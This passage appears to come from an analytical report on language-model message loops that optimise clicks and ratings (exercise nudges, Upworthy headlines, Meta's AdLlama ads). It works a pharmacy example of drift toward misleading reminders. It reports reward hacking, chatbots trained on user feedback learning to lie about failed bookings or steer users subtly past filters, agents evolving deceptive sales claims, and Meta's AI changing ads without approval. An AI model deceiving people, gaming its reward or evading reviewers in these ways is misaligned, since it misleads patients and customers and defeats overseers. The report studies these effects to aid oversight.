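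The trial also provides no evidence that anyone exercised more. The bandit learned from helpfulness ratings, and the papers report no step counts. Only 28 people completed both questionnaires about motivation. In the second, which fell in the final exam period, they reported less guilt about not exercising but agreed more that exercise was a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Everyone had received a mixture of conditions, so the trial could not have shown which method caused even a clear change.

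### What the hybrid makes visible

People fix the hybrid's list of strategies in advance. If a health service considers loss framing too frightening for anxious patients, it can remove it from the list, and the bandit can never choose it. As with any bandit, the service can also inspect the bandit's estimates and cap a strategy's share of messages.

The rule is explicit enough for an outsider to find mistakes in it. Song and colleagues call their bandit "contextual", meaning that it considers the participant's situation. Their formula for the expected rating adds one part for the participant's state that day and another for the strategy. But the first part is the same for all four strategies, so it can't affect which one scores highest. Suppose the bandit draws 3.4 for gain framing and 3.1 for loss framing. If the participant's state adds 0.2, the totals are 3.6 and 3.3, and if it adds 0.8,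 they are 4.2 and 3.9. Gain framing scores higher both times. To match strategies to people, the formula would need terms that let a strategy's value depend on the person's state. Song and colleagues tested such terms in their later analysis and found no clear effects, so leaving them out may have made little difference.

If the language model chose the strategy, the choice would be much harder to check. The prompts asked the model to explain its decisions, but such explanations are not reliable records of how it made them. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer.

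The hybrid also limits drift. If a false sentence gets a rating of 5, the system raises only its estimate for the strategy. It doesn't store the sentence or prompt the model to write more like it. PAME-AI, by contrast, copied successful wording into its next set of messages.

### What it leaves open

The four fixed texts need checking only once. In the three conditions with a language model, participants rated 569 generated messages, each with new wording that nobody had tested. The published algorithm for the hybrid has no step between writing a message and delivering it.

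One of the hybrid's sample messages praises a student for using a treadmill during exam preparation and adds that "many peers are also finding creative ways to stay active". The model had no information about peers, since its inputs were the student's own scores and note and the name of the strategy. The claim may have been true, but the model had no evidence for it, and its prompt prohibited assumptions that the data didn't support. The strategy pushed the model towards this because social comparison requires a fact about other people, and the system supplied none. The fixed text has a similar problem, since it says that many others in the participant's group are meeting their walking goals. But a reviewer could check that claim once against the group's records and then correct it for everybody.

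The ratings don't show whether a message was accurate, and the bandit credits each good rating to the whole strategy. If messages with invented claims about peers get good ratings, the bandit will gradually choose social comparison more often, and the number of invented claims will rise. The bandit's record would be more useful if it separated social comparison messages based on real group data from those without any. The service could then block the second kind.

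Personal notes create another risk. Participants told interviewers that they shared more with the app than they would with other people, including anxiety and, in one case, the death of a relative. They liked messages that responded to what they had written. But the notes that help a model write considerate messages also reveal where a person is vulnerable. Approving "loss framing" as a strategy could allow the model to write either a mild reminder about poor sleep or a message that plays on somebody's grief.

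### Can a language model do the exploring itself?

When the language model chose the strategy in the Toronto trial, it picked gain framing 60 to 70% of the time. Gain framing got the best ratings, so this wasn't necessarily a bad choice. But the model favored gain framing even in the condition without history, where it had no ratings to learn from. The preference must have come from its training or its prompt, and without ratings the model could not have corrected a preference for a worse strategy.

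Early experiments gave little reason to trust models with this task. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had models choose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped trying the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of the longest runs. Only one combination of model and prompt produced adequate exploration. It used GPT-4, a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and, importantly, a summary of each button's results calculated by ordinary software. In a few other set-ups, the model failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

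Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested the two skills separately, and a later version of their paper includes GPT-5 models. Given the full record of a simple five-option problem, GPT-5 mini always identified the option with the best results. Problems were harder when the best option depended on the circumstances. In one such problem, with options described in words, a simple linear regression chose correctly about 70% of the time, and every language model tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse.

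Models were much better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins asked them for ten films that a user might like, then used a standard bandit algorithm to test the suggestions over 1,000 rounds. The lists from two small models earned total scores of 735 and 672, compared with 570 for random films. This supports the hybrid's division of labour, although exploration also requires deciding how often to try each candidate.

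Guiomar and colleagues compared how people and language models gather evidence in a game with four buttons. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and players had between 2 and 15 presses to identify the 90% button. The best models succeeded about as often as people, around 61% of the time. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence as well as people or better when they reasoned at length, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press next. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple rules for balancing exploration and exploitation beat the models on every task. The models often settled early on a fairly good answer and searched only near it.

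Training can make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment a small model discovered when it had no task. Its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after training with rewards for completing tasks. A model trained to win clicks might similarly try fewer kinds of message, though nobody tested that here.

These experiments all predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may explore considerably better. Even if they do, a separate bandit would be easier to oversee.

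### Headlines: predictions as a head start

A language model can also help a bandit by predicting which messages will do well. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested this on 17,681 headline experiments that the news publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In each experiment, Upworthy showed readers several headlines for the same article and counted the clicks.

The predictions alone were weak, as they were in the prescription trials. Random guessing would have found the best headline 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 did about as well, and GPT-4 reached at most 40%. A small Llama 3 model that Ye and colleagues trained on thousands of Upworthy's experiments reached 47%.

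Their method, LOLA, treats each prediction as a limited amount of earlier data. If the model predicts a click rate of 2%, the bandit starts as though 1,000 people had already seen the headline and 20 had clicked. If 1,000 real readers then produce only 10 clicks, the combined estimate falls to 30 clicks in 2,000, or 1.5%. The bandit adds a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. It also calculates a total from the real clicks alone and uses the lower of the two, so an overoptimistic prediction can't keep a poor headline in circulation for long. It then shows the headline with the highest total.

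Ye and colleagues compared the methods in simulations based on the recorded click rates. With an average of 50 views per headline, LOLA got 8.7% more clicks than a standard A/B test and about as many as the predictions alone. With 1,000 views per headline, it got about 5% more clicks than either of them and 2.2% more than an ordinary bandit. The simulations involved no live readers and used headlines that were already written, so they don't show how the method would work in a loop that keeps producing new text.

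They also don't show whether the extra clicks went to accurate headlines. In one of Upworthy's experiments, a headline about New York's last chance to protect its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. Another called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" and got 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate. A better bandit would have moved readers to the exaggerated headline sooner. Ye and colleagues acknowledge concerns about clickbait and suggest rewarding something else, such as reading time.

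LOLA's fixed list of texts has an advantage over the Toronto hybrid's fixed list of strategies, because people can read every text before the test begins. A health service could have a model propose 50 exercise messages, approve the accurate ones, and let a bandit choose among those. New wording would reach recipients only after another review. But the service could no longer reply to each person's note, which may be what the Toronto participants liked most.

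## Facebook ads: a model trained on click-through rates

The bandit in the Toronto trial stored what it learned in a table that people could inspect. Meta, which owns Facebook, instead used past clicks to change the weights of AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training and reports a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers.

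AdLlama ran inside Text Generation, a Facebook tool for businesses creating ads. For example, a bookshop owner types in an invitation to visit and the model suggests other wordings. The owner can edit or ignore these, and chooses up to five versions to run. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

### From clicks to a reward model

Before the tool existed, many advertisers wrote several versions of an ad themselves and let Facebook test them. Facebook's records therefore included ads with the same picture and target audience but different text. Jiang and colleagues took English texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs, each containing two texts from the same ad with different click-through rates.

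They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores an ad text. If *d* is the first text's score minus the second's, the predicted probability that the first has the higher click rate is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the texts that actually had the higher click rates. A model the researchers trained to predict the click rate itself was worse at ranking similar texts.

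The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs not used in its training, only a little better than a coin toss. Part of the problem is noise in the records. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will come out ahead about 29% of the time, so even a perfect judge would disagree with many recorded winners. Facebook's system also influenced who saw each version, so a text could have won partly because it reached people who click a lot.

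### From the reward model to the writer

AdLlama started as a copy of an earlier ad writer, which Meta had made by training a small 2023 model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) to imitate good rewrites. In reinforcement learning, AdLlama rewrote an existing ad, the reward model scored the rewrite, and an algorithm adjusted AdLlama's weights based on the score. No Facebook user saw these rewrites, because the training used the reward model's predictions instead of real clicks.

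The training maximised this quantity, averaged over many ads:

score − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × length

The distance measures how far the writer's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the starting model. The length penalty was needed because the writer tended to produce longer and longer ads. The constants β and α set how much each penalty counts.

Even with these penalties, the scores kept rising after the texts had begun to get worse, and some texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the mistakes of whatever scores it. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to help choose a saved version of the writing model.

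The second reward model can catch text that scores well only because of a quirk in the first one. It is much less useful against a false claim that attracts clicks, because both reward models learned from clicks. Suppose many shops mention free delivery in one version of an ad and leave it out of another, and the version that mentions it usually gets more clicks. These shops do offer free delivery, but the reward model learns only that the phrase increases clicks. Training could then make the ad-writing model more likely to add "free delivery" to an ad for a shop that charges for it.

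Jiang and colleagues don't report whether anything like this happened. They do say that the model-written examples used to train the earlier ad writer had higher rates of "hallucination" (invented content) than those written by people. A model can therefore stay close to its starting model and still write inaccurate ads.

### The test with advertisers

The test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024. Meta randomly assigned 17,217 US advertisers to AdLlama and 17,632 to the imitation model. The advertisers together created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted clicks on all the direct-response ads each advertiser created during the test, whether or not the text came from the tool.

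Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those without it, roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The p-value was 0.03, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. The raw rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

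It's also unclear how much of the increase came from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created about the same number of ads but 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8). Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Facebook's system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average AdLlama text was no better.

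The paper describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, although it reports no data on purchases. The researchers measured clicks because purchases are rarer and so harder to measure precisely.

The researchers also did not measure whether the ads were accurate, or whether buyers later felt misled. This is an important gap, because some other experiments have found that training a model to persuade increases fabrication. Meta could have filled it fairly easily by checking the claims in a random sample of texts from each group against the advertisers' websites. About 1,000 texts per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 5% to 8%. Because Meta had assigned the models at random, it could have attributed such a rise to AdLlama.

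### The advertiser as reviewer

Advertisers have to select each AI-written text before anyone else sees it. They are ideal reviewers in one respect, because they know their own prices, stock and delivery terms. A bookshop owner can immediately spot an invented discount that an outside reviewer would have to check.

The owner also has a good reason to reject the discount, since the shop would have to honour it or deal with angry customers. But the owner has much less reason to reject "Almost sold out!" when the shelves are full, because that claim mostly harms the customer, who buys in a hurry, and the shop may well gain from it. Repeat business, complaints and advertising law give the owner some reason to be honest, but they matter less to a seller who never expects to see the same customer twice. So this kind of review is likely to work best against errors that cost the advertiser money.

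Jiang and colleagues don't say how often advertisers rejected or edited a suggestion, or why. They propose that a future reward model could weight a text's click rate by the likelihood that an advertiser will select it. This makes commercial sense, because a text that nobody selects is useless. But it would also train the model to get its texts past the advertisers who review them. If advertisers usually rejected false discounts but accepted false claims of scarcity, the model would learn to write fewer of the first and more of the second.

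### People and an AI agent making ads together

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded how people work when they write together with a model. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and others with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad.

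People working with the agent each submitted 50% more ads than people in human pairs. Independent raters scored their text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale and their images slightly lower. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, leaving more of the writing to the agent. The study counted typing as editing, and the agent did much of the typing, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean that people checked the text less carefully.

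Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the 11,024 ads on the social network X, where they got 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Teams with an agent had about the same click rate as teams without one. Given the standard error, their true rate could be anywhere from about 6% lower to 4% higher. Ju and Aral argue that the agents' better text raised clicks by about 1%, an effect that does not show up in the overall comparison. This estimate is less certain than the overall comparison because they did not assign text quality at random.

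Each ad received only about four clicks. X showed the ads in groups of five, and if all five were equally good, chance would typically give the most-clicked ad about six clicks and the least-clicked about two. An agent pipeline that kept the most-clicked ad from each group and based the next round on it would be selecting ads mostly by chance.

The texts made with the agent were also more alike. The researchers used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and measured how far each person's texts were, on average, from the average text in the same condition. This distance was roughly 30% smaller for people who worked with the agent. People who left more of the writing to the agent produced more typical texts, while those whose messages to it stuck to the task apparently lost no variety. But people chose how to work, so the study can't show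 that working differently would have preserved the variety.

A message loop can therefore produce many variants but explore very little, because ten rewrites from one model may all try much the same idea. Variety also matters for training the next model. AdLlama's reward model learned from texts that advertisers had written by hand, which included odd ideas. If Meta trained a successor on ads that its own models had helped write, the successor would have less varied wording to learn from. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama only once, on past data, and suggest that repeated rounds with real feedback could discover new kinds of ad, but this would require some of the new ads to differ substantially from earlier ones.

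### Automated ads in 2026

In June 2025, Reuters reported that Meta wanted brands to be able to create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026 (*Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports*, 2025). Much of the process is now automatic. With Meta's Advantage+ tools, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version (Rijo, *Explaining Advantage+*, 2026).

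In June 2026 Meta also announced a tool that identifies which of a brand's ads are working, generates new ones based on them and tests the new ads. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). It offered the tool to selected advertisers first. Meta also called it a shared space for creative and media teams, which suggests that people still decide what to run.

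In other cases Meta has shown people AI-made versions that the advertiser never approved. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Marketing Brew that the company tests AI creative on a small share of ad views, and said that advertisers can opt out (*Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026). The British clothing brand Snag learned about its altered ads when customers complained. Its chief executive, Brie Read, said that some of the images made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women (Parisi, *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, 2026). Read put the share of altered ads at 5% and said that Snag had already opted out of every AI feature it could. The game publisher Finji reported a similar problem with TikTok. An executive at another agency told Parisi that she had seen no other ads go out without consent, so it's hard to tell how common this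 is.

These complaints are mostly about pictures, but text can change too. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to agencies, Meta's tools have added links and translated copy in running campaigns without a request. In the clearest case, Meta's system took offers from a shop's website and put them in the shop's ads, even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original ad (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*). The offers were real, but an ad can make a real offer misleading by leaving out its conditions.

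This means that an advertiser can approve an ad without having seen everything that customers will see. It does not establish that Meta writes, tests and replaces whole sales texts without any approval.

Meta's new terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI features create or change, even when Meta switches those features on. Meta postponed the terms' start from October 30 to November 20, 2026, according to *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The terms give advertisers a stronger reason to check their ads, but advertisers can't reject text they never see. Meta controls the tools but doesn't know whether a particular shop's claims are true. Its fraud filter is a weak substitute for the advertiser's check. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (OECD, 2025) reports that the filter blocks an ad only when it rates fraud as at least 95%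 likely.

Advertisers could leave Meta, but many stay because the ads work, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*. The agency Brainlabs warns that Meta's AI can improve a brand's results without the brand learning what worked (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*).

Meta's AI creative tools are hard to keep switched off. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), one agency said that many AI changes are on by default and that Meta can apply new ones to ads already running. Another found that the features came back on when it duplicated an approved ad. The setting for website discounts is in a separate part of Meta's software. An advertiser who wants to review every text therefore has to keep checking live ads as well as drafts.

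## A worked example: how selection spreads misleading messages nobody asked for

PAME-AI, the Toronto bandit and AdLlama all produce more of whatever people respond to, but none of their trials measured how often the messages misled people. The following example shows what would happen if a few messages were misleading. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real pipeline.

### Doubling the odds

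Suppose a pharmacy uses a language model to write a large batch of refill reminders, and one in 20 is misleading. Nobody asked for misleading messages, but the model was trained on a great deal of advertising and sometimes makes up a deadline. The pharmacy tests the batch and discards the messages with the lowest click rates. The model then writes a new batch with the same mix of honest and misleading messages as those the pharmacy kept.

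The first batch has one misleading message for every 19 honest ones. If misleading messages are twice as likely to survive each round, the number for every 19 honest ones doubles each time, to two, four, eight, 16 and then 32. The misleading share rises from 5% to 9.5, 17, 30, 46 and 63%. After five rounds, most of the messages are misleading, although the instructions have not changed. This kind of rise in misleading or manipulative content that no one specified is called drift.

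If misleading messages are *w* times as likely to survive as honest ones, each round multiplies the ratio of misleading to honest messages by *w*.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, used similar reasoning to explain why weak research methods persist. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, the variation affects survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit it. In their simulation no scientist cheats, but methods still get worse because sloppy methods produce more publishable results and labs that publish more have more imitators. A message loop meets the conditions for selection if its messages differ, some differences win clicks, and the next batch resembles the winners.

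The percentages are averages for a large batch, and results from a small batch depend much more on luck. If one of 20 messages is misleading and four survive, misleading messages will make up either 25% of the next batch or none of it. Two pharmacies with identical software could end up with very different messages.

### What makes selection stronger or weaker

The size of *w* depends on how much misleading wording helps and how the pharmacy picks its winners. Suppose the scores of honest messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of misleading messages follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. This advantage is modest, since an honest message would still outscore a misleading one in 36% of random pairings.

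If the top fifth of the batch survives, the cut-off is a score of about 0.87. About 35.5% of misleading messages score higher than that, compared with 19.2% of honest ones, so *w* is 1.85. As misleading messages become more common, the cut-off rises and *w* rises slightly, to 2.04 when they make up half the batch. With *w* recalculated each round, the misleading share after five rounds is 57% instead of 63%.

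Stricter selection makes the same small advantage count for more:

| Messages that survive | Honest ones surviving | Misleading ones surviving | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 49% | 68% | 1.39 |
| Top fifth | 19% | 36% | 1.85 |
| Top twentieth | 4.6% | 11.9% | 2.56 |
| Top hundredth | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.46 |

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the messages' true click rates are around 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and misleading wording adds half a point. If each message goes to 100 people, chance typically shifts its measured rate by three points, so many of the winners are just lucky and *w* is only 1.24. It rises to 1.57 with 900 people per message and 1.81 with 10,000. A large trial therefore spreads misleading wording faster than a small one.

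In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) mathematically analysed models that learn from their own selected outputs. In their set-up, a person picks one of *K* outputs, usually a better one, and the next model trains on the picks. No kind of output can become more than *K* times as common in one round, so the model drifts more slowly when the person chooses between two candidates than among 50. If each new model trains only on these picks, eventually only the highest-scoring kind of output remains.

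They also show that when *K* is very large, *t* rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning with β = 1/*t*, where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in AdLlama's training. Going from five rounds to ten therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. A pipeline that never changes a model's weights can drift in much the same way if its new messages copy the mix of the old winners.

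### How much a reviewer has to catch

If a pre-deployment reviewer catches a share *c* of the misleading messages before the test and never rejects an honest one, each round multiplies the odds by *w*(1 − *c*). The misleading share falls only if this number is below 1, so with a *w* of 2 the reviewer must catch more than half. Catching 60% brings the share down from 5% to 1.7% in five rounds. Catching 40% only slows the rise, and the share still reaches 11.6%. If the pharmacy keeps just the top hundredth of its messages, the reviewer must catch 71% to stop the share from rising.

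Rejecting honest messages raises the share of misleading ones that the reviewer has to catch. If the reviewer rejects a fifth of the honest messages, that share must exceed 60% instead of 50%. Rejecting 30% of all messages at random doesn't change the proportion that are misleading, however strict the process looks.

The example also assumes that the model's rewrites keep the same mix of honest and misleading messages. If the model instead turns 2% of honest messages into misleading ones each time it rewrites them, a reviewer who catches 60% of misleading messages no longer eliminates them. Their share settles at about 10% of drafts, because new ones replace those the reviewer removes.

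Adding fresh material to each batch can limit the spread of misleading messages. If half of every batch came from the original model and prompt, with the original 5% of misleading messages, the misleading share would level off at about 17% even without review. If that half came from a library of honest messages that people had already checked, the share would slowly fall, to 4% after five rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when people's tastes also change in response to what they see. Training only on users' picks amplified the initial biases, but enough reference data led to a single stable outcome regardless of the starting point. The pharmacy would learn more slowly with this approach, since half of its messages would not draw on the results of earlier trials.

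### Blatant and subtle deception

A single catch rate hides the difference between blatant and subtle messages. Suppose half of the misleading messages are blatant, such as the reminder with the false 6 p.m. deadline, and half are subtle, such as the true but misleading "We return uncollected refills to stock". The reviewer catches 90% of the blatant messages and 20% of the subtle ones, and both kinds are twice as likely as honest messages to survive the test. Each round then multiplies the ratio of blatant to honest messages by 0.2 and the ratio of subtle to honest messages by 1.6.

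| Drafts after round | Blatant | Subtle | Share of misleading drafts the reviewer would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 9.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 14.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 21.6% | 20% |

At the start the reviewer catches 55% of misleading messages, above the required 50%. After the first round the share of drafts that are misleading falls from 5% to 4.5%, and the number of rejections drops by more than half. A manager could easily mistake this for a sign that the pipeline had learned not to produce misleading messages. In fact the blatant messages are disappearing and the subtle ones are taking over, so the catch rate falls to 20% although the reviewer is as careful as before. After five rounds about 22% of drafts are subtly misleading, and 18% of the messages that go out are misleading even after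 the reviewer has removed some.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect. The researchers repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the chatbot had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

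The filter was a language model screening training data, so the result doesn't show how well a human would review finished messages. It suggests that the 20% in the invented example may be too generous to the reviewer in the long run, since a model can find wording the reviewer has never seen. In another task, where simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful encouragement from the borderline cases that got through.

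Statements that are true but misleading aren't necessarily less harmful than unsupported claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. It scored each decision from −1 for a product that lacked what the shopper needed to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Before the training, misleading truths were associated with a drop of 0.49 in this score and unsupported claims with a drop of 0.58. Afterwards, the drop was 0.89 for misleading truths and 0.53 for unsupported claims. Misleading truths also became much more common. These figures come from a regression and may partly reflect other differences between the conversations, but they give no reason to treat a message as safe because it is literally true.

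### Spreading through a written lesson

So far each batch has inherited its mix from the surviving messages. An agent pipeline can also pass on a trait through the lessons it writes down, without copying any text. Suppose every message that survives the first round is honest, and the most effective is "collect it by Friday and you won't miss a dose". That is true for the patients who received it. The agent records that urgency works, so in the next round it writes urgent reminders for everyone, including patients with weeks of medicine left, and has to invent a reason for them to hurry. If one message in five contains an invented reason, the misleading share rises from zero to 20% in a single round. Removing misleading messages from the first round's survivors would not have prevented this, because there were none.

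*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn in this way. Two agents competed for a contract by describing their services to a client, which was also a language model and couldn't check their claims. After one session, each agent wrote down what it had learned and rewrote its own instructions. When given no guidance about honesty, all six models tested then made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

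Before they learned anything, the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94% of sessions, so the experiment shows deception increasing from a high level. It also covers only one update. Its results on transfer are more relevant to a message loop. When agents used a strategy from one scenario in nine new ones, two models that had been told to develop deceptive strategies won every time, while honest strategies carried over less well. A lesson such as "urgency works" could move from refill reminders to vaccination messages, even though nobody would think of copying the reminder text into them.

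Telling the agents to value honesty had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under that instruction, so valuing honesty didn't rule out winning. Gemini and Kimi K2 made deceptive claims in fewer of their turns, but they made more such claims in total.

Records of past successes can have the same effect even if no one turns them into a rule. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave leading models manually written records of earlier actions and the feedback on them, in areas such as sales and medicine. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, models including GPT-5 repeated what had scored well even though it harmed the customer or the business. An agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one.

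### Goodhart's law

The pharmacy wants patients to take their medicine, but it selects messages for clicks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s.

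Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The invented example is mainly a case of the one called regressional Goodhart, where anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. Part of that gap is luck, which also causes the winner's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, because one can use Bayesian statistics to discount high scores. Discounting corrects for luck, but it removes the advantage of misleading messages only if somebody has identified which messages are misleading. Testing on more recipients doesn't remove that advantage either, because misleading messages really do score higher.

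The written lesson is closer to causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers may be longer because they contain more information, so a system that rewards length will get longer answers that are no better. Similarly, deadlines may get clicks because real deadlines are worth knowing about, but an agent can add a deadline to a message when no real one exists.

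In extremal Goodhart, optimising hard for a measure leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. If every pharmacy text sounded urgent, patients might start ignoring the ones that mattered. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, but drift can happen without such a party.

Results can improve overall even when Goodhart's law applies. Suppose the score in the example measures how useful a message is, except that misleading wording adds 0.5. After one round of keeping the top fifth, the surviving honest messages are on average 1.42 standard deviations more useful than a typical message, and the surviving misleading ones 1.05. Patients could be better served on average while more of them are misled. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the law has only a weak effect when the gap between measure and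 goal follows a bell curve. But if a few messages have a huge gap, for instance because a frightening lie triples the click rate, the messages with the very highest scores can be less useful than those scoring slightly lower.

### When drift doesn't happen

If honest messages do just as well, *w* is 1 and selection doesn't change the share of misleading messages. If they do better, selection removes the misleading messages without a reviewer. This may well happen for some audiences and products, but reasoning about incentives can't establish whether it does. Later experiments with simulated audiences and a courtroom game measured drift directly, and the size of the effect depended on the model and the task.

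A metric that counts later regret can also bring *w* below 1. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out that the television lacked the desired resolution. They then tested both online with 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But once people learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. Immediate ratings alone would have given no basis for selecting the assistant that misled fewer buyers. For the pharmacy, the later outcome could be collected prescriptions or opt-outs.

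Drift also can't begin if the model never writes anything misleading, since doubling zero gives zero. A starting share close to zero only delays it. With a *w* of 2, misleading messages grow from one in a thousand to half the batch in ten rounds. Some models start much higher. *Deception at Scale* (2025) describes a study by Krauß and colleagues in which GPT-4 built websites with instructions to increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Every site contained at least one manipulative design feature. GPT-4 is an old model, so an overseer would need to check the starting share for the current one.

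### What an overseer would have to measure

The starting share is the easiest quantity to estimate, because the model can write extra drafts that nobody sends. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 9.5% between two rounds, someone would need to label about 520 drafts from each round, far more than PAME-AI's 20 messages. Comparing drafts written with and without the lesson file would also show whether the lessons make the model write misleading drafts more often.

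Measuring *w* requires labels for the losing messages as well as the winners. In a test of 1,000 messages, 50 of them misleading, about 18 of the misleading ones would reach the top fifth. The estimate of *w* would be close to 1.85, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.8, so the catch rate needed to stop drift could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. An overseer who can't narrow that range should plan for the higher figure.

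An overseer can measure the reviewer's catch rate by adding drafts known to be misleading to the review queue and removing them before anything goes out. The overseer needs to count blatant drafts, subtle drafts and honest drafts rejected by mistake separately. The ordinary rejection rate is a poor substitute. In the example with blatant and subtle messages, the reviewer rejects 2.8% of drafts in the first review and would reject 4.3% in the sixth, while the actual share of misleading drafts rises from 5% to almost 22%.

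All of this depends on labels, and people disagree about subtle cases. In the human studies for *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that participants' agreement on which answers were misleading or empty scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs, matched the majority's label 70 to 90% of the time. But Williams and colleagues found that such judges can miss the kind of subtle steering their booking assistant learned.

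An average can also hide harm to a minority. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to recognise those users and behave normally with everyone else. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with such users. If a pipeline tailors messages to individuals, its overseer would need to sample more heavily from messages sent to the people the pipeline could most easily exploit.

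## Simulated customers, voters and followers: models trained to win an audience

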